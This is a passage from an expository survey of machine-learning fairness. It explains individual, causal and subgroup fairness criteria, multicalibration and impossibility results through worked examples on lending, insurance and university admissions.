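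A deeper problem is that the measure already contains the moral judgments. Fleisher compares two universities that both consider race in admissions. One uses it to predict success and prefers white applicants, because racism on campus and in the job market makes Black students less likely to succeed. The other uses it to promote diversity and adds points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they have typically had less access to test preparation. Each university can construct a measure under which it treats similar people alike, and the formula provides no way to distinguish the good measure from the bad one.

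Defenders can reply that the formula collects people's moral judgments and applies them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, but it means that the judgments come before the formula. Individual fairness is then a test of consistency, which is still useful. A lender who has published a measure cannot quietly make exceptions to it, and a lender who satisfies demographic parity by selecting carefully in one group and by careless lottery in the other would fail the test.

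A similarity measure learned from human judges can still be biased, because averaging their answers removes random errors but not a prejudice that most of them share. Fleisher therefore recommends also checking group criteria, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

Fleisher's remaining objection is that some values have no common scale. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who volunteers, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire's test score then rises by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If the two had been equal before, the extra points would have put Claire ahead. He infers that no numerical measure can represent the committee's values. This inference is less convincing, because a similarity measure does not have to rank people. It could place Bridget 0.05 from Claire both before and after the new test, and place the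 two versions of Claire 0.01 apart.

### Measures that adjust for disadvantage

The measure can also take past disadvantage into account. Dwork and colleagues suggest treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group, reasoning that unequal access to resources has left some of their potential undeveloped. They propose finding the measure closest to the original that makes the earthmover distance between the groups small. Individual fairness then implies nearly equal selection rates, so the two no longer conflict.

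In the loan example, suppose the new measure compares people by their rank within their own group. The lender must then treat the top halves of the two groups alike. Everyone in the top half of group a has a 90% chance of repaying. The top half of group b consists of 110 people with a 90% chance, 280 with 50% and 110 with 10%, and half of these 500 people would default. Treating the two halves alike is reasonable if the scores understate what group b's members can do, as test scores may for students without good schools. It is much harder to defend if the scores are accurate and default harms the borrower.

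An adjusted measure also requires data on each person's group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes working without such data as an advantage of individual fairness, but a measure cannot correct for a disadvantage that is missing from its data.

### Methods that pursue both

Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that individual and group fairness are often mathematically incompatible. If a model's predictions differ between groups, equalising them afterwards means giving different results to two people with the same features and original prediction. This violates individual fairness only if the similarity measure ignores group membership, as theirs does. They also suggest that individual fairness can promote group fairness when the groups are well separated, but the earthmover result implies the opposite. If everyone in one group has a 90% chance of repaying and everyone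 in the other has a 10% chance, an individually fair rule can produce a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups.

One review lists 16 works on combining group and individual fairness, most of which do so during training. The most common method adds two penalties to the model's prediction error, one for differences between groups and one for treating similar people differently. Engineers set the weight of each penalty and can plot how accuracy and both kinds of fairness change with the weights. Some settings improve both kinds of fairness at once.

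The evidence for these methods is narrow. Nine of the 16 works use the Adult income dataset, and COMPAS and German Credit are also common. Only nine have public code, and just one systematically examines how the amount of computation trades off against fairness and accuracy. Most of the methods also require each person's group during training, which lenders often do not know. Benítez-Peña and colleagues find little guidance on how to choose the weights, so engineers still have to decide how much unequal treatment of similar people to accept for a given reduction in the gap between groups.

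## Causal definitions

Independence, separation and sufficiency are observational criteria. Anyone who knows the joint distribution of features, group, score and outcome can check them, without knowing why the groups differ. Under causal definitions, fairness depends on whether group membership influenced the decision, and through which causal paths.

### Two banks with identical statistics

Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that no observational criterion can distinguish. In each, a bank predicts repayment as accurately as its information allows. An arrow means one thing influences another.

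| | Profiling bank | Wealth bank |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | home language ← group → repayment → financial record | group → wealth → repayment |
| Most accurate score | record + group | wealth |
| Most accurate score that satisfies separation | record | wealth − group |

The group is coded as 1 or −1, and each group contains half of the applicants. At both banks, a person with score R repays with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2R)). An applicant from the first group with a score of 1 therefore has an 88% chance of repaying, and an applicant from the second group with a score of −1 has a 12% chance. At the profiling bank, these two have the same financial record, 0, and their scores differ only because of their groups. At the wealth bank, one is richer than the other, and the bank does not use the group.

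Hardt and colleagues prove that group, outcome and scores have the same joint distribution at both banks, so any observational criterion is either satisfied at both or violated at both. Both scores satisfy sufficiency but violate separation. To satisfy separation, the profiling bank has to stop using the group, while the wealth bank has to start using it. More columns of data do not distinguish the banks, because a dataset in which wealth always equals record plus group fits either diagram.

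*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) gives a more general theorem. Even if everyone agrees that the group is allowed to influence a score through certain features, such as wealth, no observational criterion can generally determine whether the group also influences the most accurate score by some other route.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a gap. But each department chose its own students, and the figures Barocas and colleagues give for the six largest departments look quite different.

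| Department | Acceptance rate, women | Acceptance rate, men | Female applicants | Male applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 60% | 25 | 520 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher acceptance rate in four of the six departments, but across all six combined, the rate was 30% for women and 44% for men. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because men and women applied to the departments in different proportions. Departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants, received applications from 51% of the men but only 7% of the women.

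Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed the figures at the time and concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole. They thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded fields. Barocas and colleagues reply that the data, which contain no measure of qualifications, cannot settle this. Some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised in ways that put them off. The women who applied to such a department anyway may have been better qualified than the men, in which case equal acceptance rates would be a sign of discrimination.

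Comparing men and women within a department can also introduce a distortion. Suppose an applicant's state of residence affects both their choice of department and their chance of admission. The men and women who choose the same department may then tend to come from different states, and the comparison mixes the effect of sex with the effect of residence. If the university had cut the budgets of departments that attracted women, the effect would appear only as low acceptance rates in those departments, and a diagram of individual applicants would not represent the budget decision.

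### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable. Each equation determines a variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the model. In the model, an intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value.

Setting a variable to a value differs from observing that value. In a toy model from Barocas and colleagues, half the population exercises, and exercise prevents both excess weight and heart disease. Among people who do not exercise, each condition occurs with probability 1/3, independently of the other. The overall risk of heart disease is 1/6. Learning that someone is overweight doubles the estimate to 1/3, because only people who do not exercise are overweight. Making everyone overweight would leave the risk at 1/6, because weight has no effect on heart disease in this model.

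A counterfactual concerns what would have happened to a particular person, so it also has to preserve what the facts reveal about that person.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Formally, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′:

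P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

U stands for the background factors, and A←a′ means setting the group to a′. Both sides condition on the person's actual features and group, because these are the evidence about U. Unlike individual fairness, the definition compares a person with a hypothetical version of themselves, so it needs no measure of similarity between different people.

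One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group (A = 1) like red cars more than other people do, but drive no more aggressively. Suppose that a driver's liking for red, X, and accident risk, Y, follow these equations:

X = 2A + U
Y = U

Here U is aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe. U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups, and the groups are equally large. The calculation for a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 has three steps.

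1. Infer the background factors (abduction). Since 3 = 2 + U, this driver's U is 1.
2. Change the group (action). Set A to 0 and keep U at 1.
3. Predict again (prediction). The driver's liking for red falls to 0 + 1 = 1, and the insurer's formula now uses the new values.

| Insurer's formula | Prediction for the actual driver | Prediction had the driver belonged to the other group |
|---|---|---|
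| Liking for red only: (X − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Liking for red and group: X − 2A | 1 | 1 |

The formula in the top row is the best straight-line prediction from X alone. An insurer who deletes the group column therefore bases this driver's premium partly on a taste in cars. An insurer who uses the group can subtract the effect of that taste from X and recover U, which causes accidents.

Changing only a person's recorded group while keeping every other feature the same is a different calculation. An expert witness in a lawsuit over Harvard's admissions estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have a 36% chance if only his race changed to white. Barocas and colleagues point out that this estimate is a valid counterfactual only if race influenced nothing else in his application.

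The shortcut remains popular because it needs no causal model. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run a model once with each of the two group values and average the results. On three standard datasets, this cut the gap in selection rates by up to 38% and kept accuracy within half a percentage point. Yet in the insurance example, averaging would turn a fair formula into an unfair one. The average of X and X − 2 is X − 1, which gives the driver a 2 and their counterpart a 0. Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that their version omits the causal meaning of the original definition.

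The insurance example is easy because group membership has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that Y = U + 0.5A, perhaps because discrimination has confined one group to districts with dangerous roads. The most accurate prediction then includes the 0.5A term, which counterfactual fairness forbids. Kusner and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should not be penalized for a disadvantage outside their control.

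They also suggest that their definition makes the conflict between separation and sufficiency irrelevant, because a fair predictor should aim at the part of the outcome that the group did not cause. The conflict disappears only if one accepts that part as a replacement for the actual outcome. The insurer still has to pay for the accidents that happen, and measured against those, the fair score violates both criteria, because people with equal scores differ in risk by 0.5 and people with equal risk have different scores.

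The definition is also closely linked to independence. If the features and group determine U exactly, as they do here, a prediction based on U alone has the same distribution in every group. Barocas and colleagues therefore call the definition counterfactual demographic parity.

### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They assumed that race and sex influence all three, so they could not use college grades or LSAT scores directly and instead built two fair models.

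One model, Fair K, assumes that a hidden quantity, knowledge, affects all three results and has the same distribution in every group. It infers each student's knowledge and uses it to make the prediction. The other, Fair Add, takes each student's college grades and LSAT score, subtracts the values expected for that student's race and sex, and predicts from the remainders.

| Model | Inputs | Typical error (root mean squared) |
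|---|---|---|
| Full | College grades, LSAT score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were only 5% to 6% larger than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues then simulated how predictions would change if students had been a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both the full and unaware models. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little estimated effect on grades or test scores.

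The simulation generated its students from the causal model behind Fair K, so it could not test whether that model is true. Kusner and colleagues answer that researchers usually assess causal methods this way. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a law school would want to know whether one number captures a student's knowledge and whether it has the same distribution in every group, because those assumptions determine what each student gets credit for.

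### Permitted and forbidden routes

Counterfactual fairness generally blocks every route by which a person's group could affect a decision. In the Berkeley admissions example, this would include the route through department choice. Kusner and colleagues think blocking that route is too strict if women freely chose competitive fields, and they offer a version that blocks only the routes someone has judged unfair.

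If nothing else influences both department choice and admission, the Berkeley data are enough to separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through department choice. The table below combines each sex's department choices with each sex's acceptance rates.

| | Men's choice of departments | Women's choice of departments |
|---|---|---|
| Men's acceptance rates | 44% | 30% |
| Women's acceptance rates | 51% | 30% |

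If applicants choose departments as the men did, switching from men's to women's acceptance rates raises the share admitted from 44% to 51%. This increase is the natural direct effect of being a woman. If acceptance rates stay at the men's level and only the choice of departments changes to match the women's, the share falls from 44% to 30%. This decrease is the natural indirect effect. The direct effect disappears for applicants who choose departments as the women did, because women's main advantage was in department A, where few of them applied.

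Banning only direct effects has the same weakness as fairness through unawareness, since a committee could infer an applicant's sex from the personal statement. Courts can also treat an indirect effect as discrimination, as the Supreme Court did in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, where race affected employment through education, much as sex affected admission through department choice.

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim connect such routes to legal concepts in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They divide the gap between groups into a direct effect, an indirect effect and a spurious effect, which arises when something else influences both the group and the outcome. The direct effect corresponds to disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group. The indirect and spurious effects correspond to disparate impact. If the law accepts a variable as a business necessity,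 the effect through that variable is permissible. In *Griggs*, the dispute would then concern a single arrow, from diploma to job. The diagram shows what the judges had to decide, but deciding it requires facts about the job and a view about which requirements are legitimate.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that sees only an applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, which raise scores both by preparing students for college and by teaching them to take tests. The college might accept race's effect on scores through preparation but forbid its effect through test coaching. Suppose a student scores 1,100, but in another racial group would have had better opportunities, adding 60 points through preparation and 40 through test coaching. Counterfactual fairness compares the student's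 chance of admission at 1,100 with the chance at 1,200. Path-specific fairness changes only the effect of test coaching, so it compares the chance at 1,100 with the chance at 1,140.

### Choosing a causal model

All these calculations depend on the diagram, and plausible diagrams can differ. Religious upbringing may affect how much education people get, but education may also lead people to leave their religion. In the American data that Barocas and colleagues cite, between 20% and 40% of respondents changed their reported religion at least once over four years. If religion affects education, adjusting for education leaves out one of the ways religion affects hiring. But if education affects religion, an analyst who doesn't adjust for education will mistake an effect of education for an effect of religion.

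Even a correct causal diagram does not determine the counterfactuals. Suppose half of each of two groups has some credential. In one possible world, group membership has no effect on who gets it. In a second, everyone's credential status would be reversed if they had belonged to the other group. In both worlds, an experiment that could assign people to groups at random would find that half of each group has the credential. But a lender who accepts only people with the credential satisfies counterfactual fairness in the first world and violates it for every applicant in the second.

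Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable. They recommend treating causal models as provisional and offer a method for approximately satisfying the definition under several competing models at once. The most cautious option, using only features that group membership cannot have influenced, needs much weaker assumptions, but in many problems few such features exist.

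A weaker definition requires only that changing everyone's group would leave the average prediction the same. Kusner and colleagues reject it because it would allow a rule that strongly harms half the population and strongly favours the other half. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for each individual, though such a guarantee is still hard to verify.

### The cost to other goals

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even if the causal model is known. They also consider a second family of definitions, based on the effects of decisions instead of the effects of group membership. Let Y(1) be whether an applicant would graduate if the college admitted them, and Y(0) whether they would graduate from another college if rejected.

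| Definition | Formula | Meaning in admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual equalised odds | Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y(1) | Equal admission rates among people who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not |
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Y(1) ⊥ A ∣ Ŷ = 0 | In every group, the same share of rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted |
| Conditional principal fairness | Ŷ ⊥ A ∣ Y(0), Y(1), W | Equal admission rates among people with the same prospects either way and the same chosen features W |

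They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college with a limited number of places, in which one group had had fewer educational opportunities. The college wanted more graduates and more students from that group. For each causal definition, they calculated which policy satisfying it best served these goals. In every case, another policy within the same limit produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Economists say that such a policy strongly Pareto-dominates the original, meaning that everyone concerned prefers it, however much weight each person gives to diversity.

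They prove that this happens for almost every possible population under counterfactual equalised odds, conditional principal fairness and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness. The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group. It also assumes that applicants' value to the college varies continuously and that some technical conditions hold. Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding and can sometimes avoid the problem, though it does not in their admissions example.

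The proof for counterfactual equalised odds starts from the fact that an undominated policy must set a threshold for each group. The definition requires equal admission rates among people who would graduate, so one group's threshold determines the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. The definition also requires equal rates among people who would not graduate. With no threshold left to adjust, these rates can match only by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would make them unequal.

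Counterfactual fairness, and the path-specific version in the example, have a more drastic effect, requiring the college to admit everyone with the same probability, as in a lottery. An applicant's chance must equal the average chance of the people they might have been in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance, this average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it does. If any test score could have become any other, the average covers the whole of the other group, so everyone there has the maximum chance. By the same reasoning, everyone in the first group does too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

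The argument fails if changing race would alter every score by the same amount. If the forbidden causal path lowers the score of every member of one group by exactly 40 points, the college can satisfy path-specific fairness by setting that group's threshold 40 points lower. Fair Add, in the law-school experiment, assumes constant effects, so a law school that accepts its assumptions can still select on grades and test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues think uniform effects would be rare, and they are probably right, since a bad school does not hold back every pupil equally. But then the lottery results from the unpredictability of the counterfactuals as well as from the definition.

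A defender can also reject the standard of comparison. Someone who believes that a college wrongs an applicant who loses a place because of race will not regard extra graduates as compensation. The theorem also gives no general estimate of how much a fair policy loses, and the loss might be very small. The same argument applies to ordinary equalised odds, so it gives no reason to return to that criterion. In American admissions, the better policies may also be unavailable, because they can require different thresholds by race, and the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in the Harvard case in 2023.

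Nilforoshan and colleagues would still use causal reasoning, but to predict each policy's effects. A college would state how much it values graduation and diversity, then choose the policy with the best expected results. It would not have to imagine an applicant as a member of another race, though it would still have to estimate how admission would affect people it has never admitted.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

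In the Berkeley diagram, sex is one node and department choice is another, with an arrow between them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misrepresents what sex is. A causal diagram relies on modularity, the assumption that one can change any mechanism without changing the others. If that assumption holds, one could remove the influence of sex on department choice, and on everything else, without changing what sex is.

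Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that separating sex from its supposed effects leaves only a bodily feature, like having a size 8 foot, because many of those effects are part of what makes sex a social status. On this view, a society's expectation that women will study certain subjects is part of what it means to be a woman there. It also helps to explain why sex discrimination is a different wrong from being mean to people with large feet. They propose diagrams of what constitutes a group, which people could use to debate which practices treat its members wrongly. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that a causal diagram can simply be reformatted as a constitutive one. The new diagram still shows how the features are related, but it does not give an auditor a number to check.

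In an older objection, the statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that only things an experimenter could in principle manipulate can be causes. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of structural causal models, disagrees because scientists can explain how the moon causes tides without being able to move it. Kusner and colleagues similarly call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard "changing a person's race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once.

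This answers Holland's objection better than that of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who argue that there is no agreed list of changes. A Black applicant's white counterpart might or might not have the same parents, neighbourhood and school. Each choice gives a different counterfactual, and the equations do not determine which one to use.

Some researchers study the perception of race instead. An experimenter can send employers identical CVs with different names and compare the replies. Barocas and colleagues object that experimenters still need an account of race to know which names, accents or clothes signal it. Such an experiment can still show that employers treat otherwise identical applications differently, which is often what a discrimination claim needs to establish. Full counterfactual fairness, however, depends on what grades or work history the applicant would have had after growing up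 as a member of another group, which the experiment cannot measure.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes criteria that keep a person's group fixed and consider different starting conditions instead, so no one has to say what changing a person's race would mean. The criteria compare the opportunities people have as members of their actual groups. On the law-school data, they can favour different models from those that counterfactual fairness favours. They still require a causal model of how starting conditions lead to grades.

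## Subgroups and the limits of any list of criteria

Anyone who checks a statistical criterion has to decide which groups to compare. Most auditors compare races and then sexes, but a lender can pass both comparisons while treating people with some combinations of race and sex very badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 250 from each combination of two races and two sexes.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
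|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 225 of 250 (90%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| White applicants | 25 of 250 (10%) | 225 of 250 (90%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Both races | 250 of 500 (50%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, yet a Black man is nine times as likely to get a loan as a Black woman. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use a more extreme version in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, with rates of 100% and 0%. They call the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Separation has the same weakness. If half of each subgroup would repay and the lender's decisions within each subgroup are unrelated to repayment, the error rates match by race and by sex but differ between subgroups.

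Ordinary training can produce milder versions of this pattern, though no real lender would follow it on purpose. Kearns and colleagues found such violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making models fairer often satisfied a criterion for single attributes but failed it badly for combinations of attributes.

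### Which subgroups to protect

A lender cannot equalise rates for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect rule is unfair to the subgroup made up of the people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues make this point and therefore fix a class of subgroups in advance, each defined in some simple way by protected attributes. Facebook's hate-speech policy worked like this in 2017, protecting any combination of protected attributes, so Black women counted as a separate protected class.

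For selection rates, their definition requires the following for every subgroup g in the class:

P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, and γ is the permitted margin. For Black women in the table, the left side is 0.25 × |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.10. The version for false positive rates compares those rates and weights each subgroup by the share of the population that is both in the subgroup and has the negative outcome.

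The weighting exists because nobody can estimate the rate of a tiny subgroup reliably, but it leaves small subgroups with little protection. If the lender accepts half of all applicants and γ is 0.01, it can refuse every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of applicants and still meet the criterion. Each added attribute makes a subgroup smaller, so people with several disadvantages are the most likely to be in subgroups too small for the criterion to protect.

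### Auditing as a learning problem

There are about 262,000 ways to choose which of 18 yes-or-no attributes a subgroup's members must have, and about a trillion ways with 40 attributes. The main obstacle for an auditor is the time it takes to search through the subgroups, not the amount of data, because the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

An auditor can search by trying to predict the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. In the table, guesses based on race alone or sex alone are right half the time. Guessing that the lender refuses Black women and accepts everyone else is right 70% of the time. When a lender accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy exceeds 50% by twice the subgroup's weighted gap, here 2 × 0.10. The subgroup that best predicts the decisions therefore has the largest violation.

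Kearns and colleagues prove a general form of this equivalence. Auditing is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in a given class does so by a set margin. If standard assumptions in complexity theory hold, no efficient algorithm can always do this, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, auditors can use methods such as logistic regression, which often succeed at learning tasks that are hard in the worst case. A subgroup found this way proves a violation, but the lender may still be violating the criterion even if the search finds nothing.

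The same search can help train a fairer model. Kearns and colleagues set up a game between an Auditor, which identifies the worst-treated subgroup in each round, and a Learner, which retrains the model with a penalty for that unequal treatment. The final rule uses a model chosen at random from all the rounds. If both players can solve their learning problems, this rule comes close to the most accurate one that meets the fairness definition. On a dataset about crime in American communities, a simpler version of the game approximately equalised false positive rates across all subgroups defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes, and the resulting rule still had some predictive value.

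### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) extends calibration by group in a similar way. A score is multicalibrated for a collection of subgroups if it is approximately calibrated within each one. Among the members of a subgroup with score v, the average chance of the positive outcome must be within a margin α of v. This condition may fail for up to a fraction α of each subgroup, because some scores will have too few people to check.

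The subgroups can overlap, and they need not involve race or sex. They can be all the sets of people that a simple computation can pick out from the data, such as every combination of four features. Limiting the subgroups in this way partly answers Hu's objection that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group. Suppose an auditor presents a set of people who, once their loans came due, had repaid more often than the lender predicted. The lender may have overlooked them, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold the lender responsible only if an efficient computation could have identified the set beforehand.

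Their algorithm has four steps.

1. Start with any score, for example one half for everyone.
2. Look for a subgroup and a score value at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than the margin.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The lender in an earlier section who used only ZIP codes shows how this works. It gave all 1,000 applicants from South a score of 50%, although their credit histories would have separated good borrowers from bad ones. Suppose the collection contains both the group of all South applicants and the subgroup with good credit histories. The algorithm finds that the 500 people in the subgroup repay 90% of the time, so it raises their scores from 50% to 90%. Only 10% of the South applicants who still have a score of 50% repay, so it lowers their scores to 10%. The lender now accepts the same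 people it would have accepted if it had used credit histories from the start.

When subgroups overlap, correcting the scores of one can introduce errors in another, but the corrections eventually end. Each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the scores and people's true chances by the share of the population it affects times the square of the shift. In the example, each of the two corrections reduces it by 0.25 × 0.4² = 0.04. If every correction affects at least 5% of the population and shifts scores by at least 5 points, each reduces the distance by at least 0.000125. If everyone starts with a score of one half, the initial distance is at most 0.25, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections.

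This calculation assumes that the lender knows the averages exactly. A real lender estimates them from a sample, and because each search depends on the results of earlier ones, the lender may correct coincidences in that sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can affect the result.

Multicalibration does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that correcting any existing model raises its mean squared error by less than 6α, and that large changes to the scores make them more accurate. The bound is reassuring only when the margin α is very small. With α = 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, while using all the information the ZIP code lender ignored would reduce the error by 0.08.

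The available data also limit the guarantee. If group membership is the only feature, a score can be multicalibrated and still give everyone in a group the same number. Multicalibration can fix a model that is too simple to represent the pattern in a subgroup, as long as that subgroup is in its collection, because each correction adds to what the model can represent.

### Stricter calibration and unequal error rates

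Multicalibration strengthens sufficiency but still conflicts with separation. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts for ten winter days in two cities. The forecast chance of rain is 80% every day in one city and 20% every day in the other, and it then rains on eight days and two days respectively. The first city's mayor could complain that its dry days were just as dry as the other city's, yet had a forecast of 80% rather than 20%. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry, so the forecasts could hardly have been better.

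Adding subgroups to the collection pushes the score towards people's true chances. A score equal to those chances usually violates separation, so adding subgroups can't be expected to make error rates more equal. It also creates more conflicts between criteria, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to every pair of subgroups with different base rates.

Extending separation to many subgroups raises a different problem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use an example from Dwork and colleagues, in which the strongest students in one group apply to study engineering and the strongest students outside that group apply to study business. An accurate prediction of success might be balanced between the groups overall, but forcing it to be balanced among engineering applicants and among business applicants would hurt qualified applicants in both groups. This seems a good reason to prefer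 calibration when there are many subgroups, at least where the recorded outcomes are trustworthy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that past discrimination can justify correcting even accurate predictions, but multicalibration does not make that correction.

### How much data multicalibration needs

The original algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to log(k)/(α^5.5 × s^1.5), where k is the number of subgroups and s is the smallest subgroup's share of the population. This number grows slowly as subgroups are added but quickly as the margin α shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the best possible rate. Its error measure, ε, is the sum of the miscalibration at each score, taken for the subgroup where that sum is largest.

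| Guarantee | Examples needed, ignoring logarithms | To cut the error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the population as a whole | 1/ε² | 100 times as many |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of subgroups | 1/ε² | 100 times as many |
| Multicalibration, number of subgroups grows as ε shrinks | 1/ε³ | 1,000 times as many |
| The same, with the original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 10 million times as many |

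A fixed number of subgroups is easier because the subgroups divide the population into a fixed number of cells, and the lender can estimate the average in each. For example, ten overlapping subgroups create at most 1,024 cells. The rate of 1/ε³ comes from a method that Noarov and colleagues published in 2025 for predictions made one after another, and the 2026 paper proves that no method can do substantially better.

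The result has two drawbacks for fairness. The error measure weights each subgroup by its size, so an error of 0.01 provides no guarantee for a subgroup that makes up less than 1% of the population. The method that achieves the best rate also draws scores partly at random, so two applicants with identical features can get different scores. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the analysis from averages to more complicated statistics of the outcome. The exponent in its bound is k + 2 instead of 3, where k depends on the statistic.

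*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) considers a forecaster who predicts one case at a time and faces the worst possible sequence of cases. Suppose the forecaster knows each case's true probability and rounds it to one of 100 values. Over a million predictions, rounding contributes at most about 10,000 to the total error, and random variation in the outcomes contributes about as much. In general, the total error grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of predictions.

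In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can slightly reduce the calibration error by moving some predictions away from the true chance so that errors cancel. The paper proves that this no longer works with as few as three subgroups of cases: those where the prediction is well above the true chance, those where it is well below, and the rest. Errors in one of the first two subgroups cannot cancel errors in the other. These subgroups depend on the predictions, however, and for a fixed number of subgroups defined only by people's features, multicalibration is no harder than calibration in this sense.

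### The finite-checklist theorem

Kearns and colleagues apply one criterion to many subgroups, whereas Matsui Smola and Smola consider many criteria for two groups. They prove that if the two groups' features have different distributions, a model that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some criterion that is not on the list. Unlike the classical impossibility theorems, this result holds even when the base rates are equal.

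A criterion here requires that some quantity that depends on a person's features, such as whether the lender accepts them, have the same average in both groups. Suppose applicants differ only in income and savings.

| | Group a | Group b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low savings | 25% | 40% | −0.15 |
| Low income, high savings | 25% | 10% | +0.15 |
| High income, low savings | 25% | 10% | +0.15 |
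| High income, high savings | 25% | 40% | −0.15 |

In both group a and group b, half the people have high incomes and half have high savings, so a lender who selects only on income or only on savings accepts 50% of each group. If 80% of people with high incomes and 40% of everyone else repay, both groups also have the same base rate, 60%. But 50% of group a has either a high income or high savings but not both, compared with only 20% of group b.

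The proof treats the last column and each criterion as arrows with four coordinates. The criterion for high income is (0, 0, 1, 1), because it counts only the people in the bottom two rows. Multiplying this arrow by the last column, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives the gap between the groups, here 0.15 − 0.15 = 0. A gap of zero means that the two arrows are at right angles, so the groups pass a checklist when their difference is at right angles to every criterion on it. But an arrow of nonzero length is never at right angles to itself, so a criterion that points in the same direction as the difference always detects it.

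With only four kinds of applicant, three well-chosen criteria can detect any difference between the two groups' distributions. Features such as income can take infinitely many values, so the distributions can differ in infinitely many independent ways. Matsui Smola and Smola use a kernel, a formula for how similar two people are, to give each person a position in a space with infinitely many dimensions. The difference between the groups is the arrow from one group's average position to the other's. They use kernels for which this arrow has zero length only if the two distributions are identical.

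Even an infinite list of criteria can fail to capture a difference between groups. Calibration amounts to infinitely many criteria, but they involve only the score and the outcome, so two groups can have the same base rate, calibration and error rates at every threshold and still differ in their features.

Every criterion of this kind would hold if the groups had identical features. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that transforming the features to remove all differences between groups fails when base rates differ, because independence and separation conflict for features just as they do for scores. Features that satisfy both carry no information about the outcome.

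### How the remaining gap shrinks

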